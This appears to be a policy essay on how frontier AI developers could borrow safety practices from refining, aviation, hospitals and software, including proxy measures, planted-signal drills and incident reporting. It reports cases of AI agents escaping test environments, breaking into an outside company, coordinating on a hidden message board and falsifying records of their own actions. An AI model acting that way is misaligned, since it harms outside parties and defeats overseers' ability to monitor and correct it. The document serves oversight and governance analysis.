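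The best precedent for AI developers comes from the technology industry. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Each service has an error budget, which is the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a team uses up its error budget, it delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the culture is designed to discourage this, and they have to allow a written review afterward.

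This shows that fast-moving software companies can delay launches to follow a rule. However, outages are frequent and obvious and drive away the company's own customers, none of which is true of the severe harms that a safety framework covers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that the method accepts "the right amount" of failure and depends on leaders who commit to it.

AI developers can probably learn a good deal from older industries about who should hear a warning, who can stop the work, and how to keep a manager from explaining the warning away. These problems come from hierarchy and deadlines, which are common at AI companies. Developers can learn much less from older industries about what the warnings will look like.

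### Five questions to ask of any program

The first three questions below are based on Cartwright and Hardie's work, and the other two on the dispute over AI. All five apply to every intervention considered from here on.

1. How did the program work? There should be a believable chain of steps from what staff did differently to less harm. If researchers know only that survey scores rose, there isn't yet a finding to carry over.
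2. What did it need? This includes things the original study took for granted, such as someone to count infections.
3. Is that present here? The answer may differ from team to team, and it should describe an ordinary busy week rather than the company handbook.
4. Can people recognize the hazard in time? A program that helps staff respond to a danger is useless if they learn of the danger only after the damage.
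5. Does the program hold when it costs a launch? Stopping a careless doctor in Michigan delayed a procedure by minutes. Stopping a model release can cost weeks, during which a competitor may release first.

What a "no" means depends on the question. If the program lacks a believable mechanism, a developer should look for another program. If a support factor is missing, the developer can sometimes build it, but should count that as part of the work the program requires. If people can't recognize the hazard in time, the program may still be worth having for more familiar hazards. A program that fails the last question may appear to work well for years, because it will fail only when someone badly wants to launch.

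### An example: a checklist before release

A hypothetical developer wants a checklist for its pre-release model testing. Staff would confirm that they had tested the exact version due for release, with the tools that users will have. They would also confirm that someone outside the team had read the raw results and that a named person had followed up every odd result. The developer's executives have read about the surgical checklist and hope for a similar benefit.

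The hospital checklists probably helped by reminding busy people of steps they already knew and by giving junior staff a reason to interrupt senior ones. The reminders should carry over quite well to AI developers, because testing a frontier model involves many steps and last-minute changes, and an exhausted team could easily run its final tests on last week's version.

**What did the intervention need?** Michigan's researchers chose five recommended practices that already had evidence behind them, picking those with the greatest effect on infections and the lowest barriers to use. They also had people willing to stop a procedure, and infection counts to show whether the effort was working. The English hospitals show that senior doctors also had to accept the rules for themselves.

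AI developers only partly meet the conditions that help checklists work in hospitals. They can use digital logs to confirm which version staff tested, which is more reliable than having a nurse check that someone washed their hands. But they have no comparable evidence on which items in an AI testing checklist reduce harm, and no monthly count to show whether the checklist is working.

The person responsible for the checklist may also lack standing. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from a safety team they didn't consider "technical enough". A consultant said that some organizations analyze hazards mainly to placate newer staff. Two complaints don't show how common these problems are, but a developer could check for both fairly easily by asking its own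 safety staff.

Time may also be short. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI, describes a scenario in which an analyst has too little time before launch to review a dataset and set safety requirements, so the product ends up with a poor safety filter. The study concludes that this kind of hazard analysis can help build a safety culture, but that a company will adopt it only if it already values safety enough to pay for it. Similarly, the developers that most need a checklist will probably be the least willing to give anyone time to fill it in.

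**Can people recognize the hazard in time?** They can if there is a good test for it. Without one, a checklist may mislead, because completing it looks like evidence of safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that anyone controlling a hazardous process needs: a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of how the system behaves. An intensive care team has all four for central-line infections. An AI developer's release team has a goal and can act, but its tests show only part of what the AI model can do, and it has no good theory of what the AI model will do next.

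A checklist used only before release would also miss some hazards. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July breach, so the checklist would not have covered it. The hypothetical developer should use a version of the list before training starts and again before its own employees get access to the model. It should also add an open-ended question, such as what surprised the testers most.

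**Does it hold when it would delay a launch?** This is the hardest question to answer in advance. Michigan's staff made an exception for emergencies, and at a company racing a competitor, every launch can feel like an emergency. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern isn't enough, and that the company must agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Otherwise staff have to win the same argument each time. For the checklist, this could mean that an unmet item automatically delays the release unless a named executive overrules the delay in writing.

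Tests can stop a launch. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That is encouraging, but the public can't see how many other launches went ahead despite doubts.

The hypothetical developer should probably adopt the checklist, because it takes few resources and will catch some forgotten steps. It should expect a result closer to Ontario's than to that of the first eight hospitals, and it shouldn't count the checklist as a change in culture. Most of the work will be finding someone engineers respect, giving that person time to read the results, and getting the chief executive to agree in advance to a delay.

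## Measuring success without injury counts

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's figures for ordinary workplace injuries had been improving, and the company took this as a sign that its refineries were safe. A frontier AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because the failures that are easiest to count are often not the ones its safety framework is meant to prevent.

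### Injury rates and explosion risk

After the accident, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety, which covers hazards such as slips and falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals from leaking, burning or exploding. It concluded that BP had misread better injury rates "as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as quoted by CBS News. According to a U.S. Department of Energy summary (2007), this gave BP a false sense of confidence.

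Personal injuries and explosions mostly have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a pipe from corroding. According to ISHN, a trade magazine, consultants reported that BP had ignored thinning pipes, run equipment tests late or badly, and failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. BP's maintenance records were probably a much better guide to the risk of an explosion than its injury statistics.

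A long period without an accident isn't very reassuring either. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that it can make people complacent, so that controls deteriorate and staff come to accept departures from safe procedure.

The panel recommended that BP work with regulators, unions and the rest of the industry on a shared set of leading and lagging indicators, according to SafetyNow, a safety training site. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators track conditions that make harm more likely. The US Chemical Safety Board also asked BP's executives to use new indicators and improve incident reporting. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published Recommended Practice 754, a standard set of indicators with four tiers. The last column below suggests what each tier might look like at an AI developer.

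| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak or other release with serious consequences | A model causes serious harm outside the company |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | A model gets into an outside system but does little damage |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as a relief valve opening | A safeguard stops a model that is trying to leave its test environment |
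| 4 | A lapse in routine safety work, such as an overdue inspection | Staff skip a planned test or leave an alert unread |

Tier 1 events are so rare that a refinery can't learn much from one year's total. Events in tiers 3 and 4 are common enough to show a trend, and unlike a sprained ankle, they are often steps toward a disaster. For example, a relief valve opens because the pressure is too high, and high pressure is one cause of refinery explosions.

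This suggests a rough test for any proxy measure, meaning something countable that stands in for a harm that is too rare or comes too late to count. A good proxy is something that would probably happen on the way to the serious accident. AI developers can't apply this test as confidently as refineries can, because nobody has yet seen the kind of serious accident they are trying to prevent.

AI developers also lack agreed definitions for the tiers used to classify events. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. AI risk management relies mainly on companies governing themselves with loosely defined thresholds. Two developers could therefore put the same event in different tiers, and each would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

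### How many incidents a study needs

A developer might hope to skip the proxies and simply count serious incidents before and after a safety program. The arithmetic is discouraging.

Suppose researchers count incidents over equally long periods before and after the program. If the program does nothing, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. If it halves the incident rate, each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the first period. The researchers need enough incidents to tell these two cases apart.

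By the usual standards, they would accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (the power). These standards give the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

incidents needed = (1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3))² ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 68

The total covers both periods. If the program worked as hoped, about 45 of the 68 incidents would come before it and 23 after.

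Suppose five companies each have two serious incidents a year, and a safety program cuts that to one. Together they have ten incidents a year before the program and five a year after it, so one year of data from each period would include 15 incidents. To detect the drop reliably, they would need about four and a half years of data from each period, or nine years in total. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, less than nine years before the end of 2026. A single company would need almost 23 years of data from each period.

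Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. A program that cut incidents by a quarter would be well worth having, but detecting that reduction at the same five companies would take about 380 incidents, or nearly 22 years of data before the program started and as many after.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumptions that incidents are independent, that nothing else changes the rate, and that staff are equally good at finding incidents in both periods. The last assumption is almost certainly false at AI developers.

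### Four proxy measures

**Time from first warning to escalation** is how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. It is probably the most direct measure of the behavior that a safety program tries to change. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when the first warning occurred.

In OpenAI's July 2026 breach, the company opened a security incident the day after an internal service crashed, which looks like an escalation time of one day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the start of the incident to July 9. It reports that OpenAI took a week or more from the first misbehavior to work out that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. A company that wanted a good score would measure from the crash to the opening of the security incident. It could also start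 the clock only when somebody files a formal report, or tell staff to escalate everything.

Better detection can make average escalation time look worse. A warning that nobody escalates has no escalation time, so the average excludes it until someone finds it. If a team escalates eight warnings in two hours each and then finds a ninth from seven months ago in old logs, the average jumps from two hours to more than three weeks, while the median stays at two hours. A developer should report the median along with the number of warnings that staff found late or never escalated.

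**The share of planned tests finished before a release decision** shows whether a developer leaves safety work unfinished when a launch date approaches. BP's overdue equipment tests are a close parallel. The easiest way to improve the score is to plan fewer tests. A developer can also improve it by counting a test as finished when nobody has read the results. Finalizing the list of tests before training ends and having someone outside the team check it can prevent some of this.

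A careful check will often increase the number of unfinished tests. The checker may find that the team ran some completed tests on an older version of the model, or may identify a new danger that calls for another test. If a team went from finishing 19 of 20 tests to finishing 24 of 30, its score would fall from 95% to 80%, even though it did more testing.

**Exceptions granted to the safety framework** show how often a developer sets its rules aside when they become inconvenient. A low number can mean that the developer follows its rules, that the rules require very little, or that managers make exceptions without recording them. A developer can also avoid needing an exception by rewriting the rule, so the count should include rule changes.

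If a company starts requiring a written record for every exception, the number of recorded exceptions will go up at first, which would be a good sign. Recording refused requests also helps. If two companies each granted 3 exceptions, but one received 12 requests and the other received 3, only the first has shown that somebody is willing to say no.

**Logged model misbehavior per test run** is the easiest of the four to collect in bulk, since software can scan the logs. But it is the weakest measure of safety culture because it mostly reflects the model and the test. A company could improve its score by training a better-behaved model while its staff went on ignoring warnings. It can also lower the rate by adding runs in which misbehavior is unlikely, or by defining misbehavior more narrowly.

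The number of incidents a developer finds depends on which records it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which it came across while gathering material for METR.

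Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the fourth incident dated from January but came to light only in August. The count rose by a third because Anthropic looked harder, not because its models got worse.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, although a Claude model may share some blind spots with the models it reviews. The wider search also shows how easily a rate can mislead. The number of known incidents rose from three to four, but the rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, from about 2 per 100,000 transcripts (three in 141,000) to less than 1 per 100 million (four in 481 million).

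None of these measures is good enough alone. Escalation time and framework exceptions are the most useful for judging culture, because both depend on what people do when a warning is inconvenient. The other two are still worth collecting, since a developer already has most of the data.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relied on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The public had little to compare that number with.

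The total combined real-world incidents with incidents in tests that companies had designed to provoke misbehavior. Some attempts to get around safeguards succeeded and others failed, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills also reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A developer that ran a million tests and saw problems in 1.5% of them would have 15,000 incidents.

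Mills takes the 1.5% figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests). The figure is the share of runs in which the model tried to escape its test environment. Anthropic emphasized that these were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping.

Other published rates differ greatly from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reports that, in monitored use inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs) involved attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the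 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

The highest of these rates is more than 2,000 times the lowest, but almost everything about the conditions differed, including the units, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in behavior between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. If each run contained 100 completions and the model misbehaved in at most one completion per run, a rate of 1.5% of runs would be 0.015% of completions. The 21% is also imprecise because it comes from only 43 runs, which makes it compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

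Severity matters as much as the rate. The actions in the UK test affected real people and organizations, whereas a blocked attempt to leave a test environment may affect nobody. A developer could sort incidents into tiers like the four above and publish a separate rate for each. Separate rates are less tidy than a single weighted score, but they prevent a fall in trivial incidents from canceling out a rise in serious ones.

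Rates are also hard to compare over time, because developers keep changing their tests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). These additions are sensible, but they could raise the measured rate of misbehavior even if the model had improved. To track a trend, a developer needs to keep some old tests unchanged and run them on every new model. It should also keep those tests out of the training data, or the trend will mostly show how well the model has learned them.

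Finally, a low rate describes only the activity that was monitored. The 0.01% figure came from Anthropic's monitoring of staff using one model. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed six days after publishing that figure occurred in security tests of other models.

### Asking staff

Logs can't show warning signs that employees noticed but decided not to mention. The Baker Panel looked for these by surveying staff and conducting interviews, and it also visited refineries and reviewed documents (Rodriguez, 2011). Each method can expose problems with the others. For example, if staff say they always finish safety tests but the records show otherwise, someone should find out why.

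An AI developer could copy this design fairly cheaply. An outside organization should run the survey, since employees with valuable shares and a good salary have reasons not to criticize their employer directly. Questions about recent events are better than questions about values, because almost everyone will agree that safety is important at their company, but fewer will be able to say that they never saw a colleague drop a concern in the past three months because a launch was close.

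Survey results should include the response rate. If 40% of staff reply and 80% of those trust management to act on a warning, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on what the other 60% think. Staff who distrust management may also be less likely to answer its surveys. Results should also be reported for each team, because a company with a thousand satisfied salespeople could have an excellent average even if the 20 people who test its models don't trust management.

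Better reporting can also lower these scores, because staff who have just learned to recognize near misses will report seeing more of them.

### A trial with planted warnings

Nobody knows how many real warnings occur, so if staff escalate ten, the company can't tell whether they caught ten out of ten or ten out of a hundred. In a planted-signal drill, organizers put a known number of realistic warning signs into normal work, such as a test result that contradicts the summary above it. They can then calculate the share that staff notice and escalate.

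Suppose teams currently catch half of the planted signals, and a developer hopes a safety program will raise this to 80%. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need about 39 drills in teams with the program and 39 in teams without it. This is far more practical than waiting for 68 serious incidents, because the developer can schedule the drills.

The figure assumes that each drill is independent, which isn't true if the same team gets several. A vigilant team will tend to catch most of its signals and a distracted one will tend to miss them, so five drills on one team are less informative than one drill on each of five teams. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

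design effect = 1 + (drills per team − 1) × correlation within teams

With five drills per team and a correlation of 0.1 between drills by the same team, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the trial needs about 54 drills on each side, or 11 teams with the program and 11 without. The correlation is a guess until somebody runs some drills. If it is 0.3, the trial needs about 85 drills, or 17 teams, on each side.

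Managers may dislike leaving half of the company out of a program they believe in. They can instead give it to every team and randomize when each team starts. Teams still waiting then serve as the comparison group, as the waiting hospitals did in Matching Michigan.

A staggered trial needs more teams, because it has to separate the effect of the program from any general improvement over the same months. One workable version randomly assigns 32 teams to four groups of eight and gives every team one drill per quarter for five quarters. No team has the program in the first quarter, and one more group starts it at the beginning of each later quarter. Half of the 160 drills therefore take place with the program. By the standard formula for such trials, this design has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80%. With 24 teams, the chance would be closer to two thirds.

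The trial would take 15 months. The company's models will change in that time, but this matters less than it would if the trial counted model misbehavior, because the drills measure what staff do.

Several details could ruin it:

- The organizers must decide beforehand what counts as success, for example that someone tells a person with the authority to stop the work within one working day.
- People who didn't design the program should write the signals. Otherwise the training may simply teach staff what a drill looks like.
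- Whoever scores the drills shouldn't know which teams have the program.
- The organizers should count false alarms. A team that escalates everything will catch every planted signal and soon exhaust whoever has to respond.
- Staff must treat every signal as real, and the organizers should reveal a drill only after someone escalates it or time runs out. They also have to make sure that no planted result ends up in a real release decision.

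Teams will talk to each other, and some that are still waiting for the program may start early, as English hospitals probably did. This would make the program look less effective than it is.

Drills can also help a developer interpret its incident counts. Suppose a company logs 40 incidents in a year when staff catch 50% of planted signals. A reasonable estimate of the true number is 80. The next year it logs 56, but staff now catch 80% of planted signals, so the estimate is 70. The reported count has risen by 40% while the estimated number of incidents has fallen by 12.5%. This correction works only if real incidents are about as easy to spot as planted ones, and some surely aren't.

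### Catastrophic risk

A successful trial would show that staff had become better at noticing and escalating the kinds of warning its designers thought of. In this example they would miss 20% of signals instead of 50%, which is 60% fewer misses. This would not show that the risk of a catastrophe had also fallen by 60%. The most dangerous warnings may be stranger and fainter than anything in the drills, and a model might hide them. Executives may also hear a warning and proceed anyway, especially if a rival is about to launch, and a drill that ends when somebody escalates wouldn't test how they respond.

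A developer also cannot show that it is safe by pointing to an absence of disasters. If five companies each went five years without a catastrophe, those 25 company-years would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a catastrophe risk of up to about 11% per company per year.

Lesser incidents provide some evidence, but how much is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept it at "low". Anthropic was reasonable to become less confident after finding that its models had broken into outside systems. But there is no established way to calculate how much a handful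 of such incidents should change the estimate, and knowing that staff pass a drill 80% of the time wouldn't provide one.

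## Reporting incidents and near misses

A reporting system collects accounts of incidents and near misses so that somebody can fix a problem before it causes serious harm. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The government created it partly because a warning had reached too few people. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly escaped a crash. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA's pilots. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA airliner made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

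### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its own reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has extensive aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, to run the program instead.

Suppose a pilot climbs 1,000 feet above the altitude that air traffic control assigned, and luckily no other aircraft is nearby. A report would go through these steps:

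1. The pilot writes to NASA and gives a name and phone number on a separate strip of the form. Controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can report too.
2. At least two analysts read the report. They are experienced aviation professionals, such as former pilots and controllers. If they spot an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. An analyst may call the pilot for more detail, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.
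4. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the strip to the pilot as proof of having reported.
5. Analysts classify the causes and add the report to a public database. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about the climb from radar, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years, among other conditions.

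NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The total can't show how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. No one has run a controlled test of the system. US airlines have become far safer since 1976, but they also got better aircraft, better training and automatic collision warnings. The case for the system rests mostly on how it works and on many examples of specific hazards that reports revealed.

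### Railroads and hospitals

In 2007, the Federal Railroad Administration began testing a similar program, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA later took over handling the reports. It removes the names from each report and sends it to a review team with members from the railroad's management, its unions and the regulator. The team looks for causes and recommends fixes to the railroad. Before a site joins, all three parties sign an agreement on which mistakes the railroad and the regulator won't punish.

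Evaluators from the Department of Transportation's Volpe Center followed the pilot sites for several years. They used surveys, interviews and the railroads' own records to study whether each site ran the program as planned, whether safety and culture improved, and whether the program was likely to last. In 2012 the regulator published interim results from one site, where the number of cars moved between incidents had risen by 31%. With the same traffic, that would mean about 24% fewer incidents (1 − 1/1.31). Labor relations improved and discipline cases fell.

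Disciplinary action fell partly because the program exempts many reporters from it. The fall in incidents is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single site that had agreed to take part, and other changes there could explain some of it. The evidence from C3RS is still better than the evidence from aviation, because the C3RS evaluators measured something other than the number of reports.

Hospitals copied other industries' collection of reports more faithfully than the rest of the process. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which started in 2003, eventually received more than two million reports a year, and no team could have properly investigated more than a tiny fraction of them. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and other industries, argued in a 2016 article that hospitals collect too many reports and do too little with them. In the US, the health department's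 inspector general found in 2012 that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered, often because staff didn't think they needed to report the event. Hospitals made few changes in response to the reports they did get.

A nurse who files three reports and gets no response probably won't file a fourth. An organization should therefore work out how many reports it can investigate and answer before it asks for more.

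### Blameless reviews in software

Many software companies hold a blameless review, or postmortem, after an outage. John Allspaw popularized the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google described its own version in a 2016 book on site reliability engineering. A company decides in advance which events, such as any loss of customer data, require a review. The people involved then write down what they saw, believed and did at each point, on the assumption that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew. The review ends with a list of repairs and who is responsible for each, and other teams can read the review.

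If an engineer expects to be fired for typing the wrong command, the company will learn that someone made an error but not why the command was so easy to get wrong. Blameless reviews are meant to prevent this. The evidence for them is weak because it comes mostly from engineers' own experience, but many employees of AI developers already know the practice, so trying it would take little effort.

The main weakness of incident reviews is that they start only after somebody recognizes an incident, which is hard when a model does something odd and nothing breaks. Reviewers can also be so careful to avoid blame that they leave out the decisions people made, which is a common complaint about OpenAI's account of its July 2026 breach.

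### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents that had left their test environment attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had seen related warning signs for about six weeks.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report doesn't mention any escalation |
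| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to an investigation | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |

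Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The events of July 5 are the most revealing. By then, two groups of OpenAI staff had come across the message board, one of them while responding to a security alert eight days earlier. Yet the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They dealt with a break-in at one service, and the repair happened to wipe the board. Agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests restarting.

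OpenAI explains this only in part. Its report says that new kinds of agent behavior don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing them can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, since researchers might see agents leaving notes for each other as a curious training result, while security staff look for intruders. The June alert may also have seemed less alarming because the test required models to hack, so signs of hacking could look like the test was going well.

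The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, changes "could" to "should" and adds that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The summary's wording is better because OpenAI acknowledges in it that the company made a mistake.

### What OpenAI changed and what it left out

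OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its incident response plan. The protocol will specify which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. Monitoring software now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

These changes suit the failure fairly well. If staff had been required to report any unauthorized communication between agents to one named person, that person could have connected the May observation with the June alert. It is less clear that better detection is the answer, because the June alert worked and the test continued anyway. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors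 for the investigation using what it had learned from this incident, so the estimate may overstate how good the monitors are.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the report for containing essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. The criticism is fair. Readers learn what the on-call staff advised on June 27, but not what those staff knew, whether they could have stopped the test themselves, or whether anyone was waiting for the results. Readers also don't learn whether the team that noticed the message board in May told anybody. OpenAI could answer these questions without naming anyone. It was still reviewing its response process when it published the report, so it may know more than it has disclosed.

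### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work and its limits in unusual detail. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in May, and virtually all the transcripts they read came from July 7 or later.

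The investigation covered only seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and the test. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. As a result, nobody outside the company has published an examination of why staff let the June test continue, even though that date fell within the period investigated. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to that model, including for its own researchers. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted.

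The investigators also had more material than they could read themselves. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators relied on AI agents instead, which made errors that took a while to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

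*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it had a much fuller set of data. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, without the extra visits, its account would have been much less accurate. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but as Jackson and Ford point out, the company got to choose the investigators and what they saw.

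Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in the future. They say this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, doesn't have this problem because it has a legal right to investigate and can set its own scope.

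In July, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calling for rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly".

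METR's proposal mostly concerns the causes of a model's behavior, such as whether training rewarded it. OpenAI found some evidence of this, since agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they weren't supposed to access. But a root-cause investigation should also cover the people involved, because retraining a model won't fix an organization in which one team's warning never reaches another.

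### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

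A report can be very short. The California code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. New York's list is the same, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

Neither law clearly covers the Hugging Face attack. Both define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of these definitions require actual harm, such as an injury. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

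Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions and falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. This strengthens the case that the attack involved deception. Lawyers could still argue at length about whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The message board in May and the alert in June would almost certainly not have qualified.

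Because the reporting period starts at discovery, it also rewards companies that discover incidents slowly. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced the connection on July 21, well within either deadline. A company that searched its logs less carefully might not have made the connection until September, and its 15 days would have started then.

These laws serve a different purpose from NASA's system, in which individuals report to a body that can't punish anyone and the lessons go to everyone who might make the same mistake. Under the laws, a company reports to an authority that may act against it, so its lawyers will word its reports carefully. California exempts the reports from public records requests but can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure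 Law* (2025). SB 53's closest equivalent to NASA's shared lessons is an annual summary of anonymized incidents, which the state must start producing in 2027.

Airlines must notify the government of accidents, and their staff can report near misses to NASA in confidence. Broader legal duties to report AI incidents would help, and Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of surprising behavior and security failures even when nobody gets hurt. But such duties would be a poor substitute for confidential reporting, because an engineer who regrets letting a test continue is unlikely to explain why in a document that will go to the attorney general.

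### Which parts carry over

This mechanism could plausibly work at an AI developer, where people close to the work notice something, an expert compares it with other reports, and somebody fixes the cause. OpenAI's staff did notice something, but they lacked the comparison with other reports.

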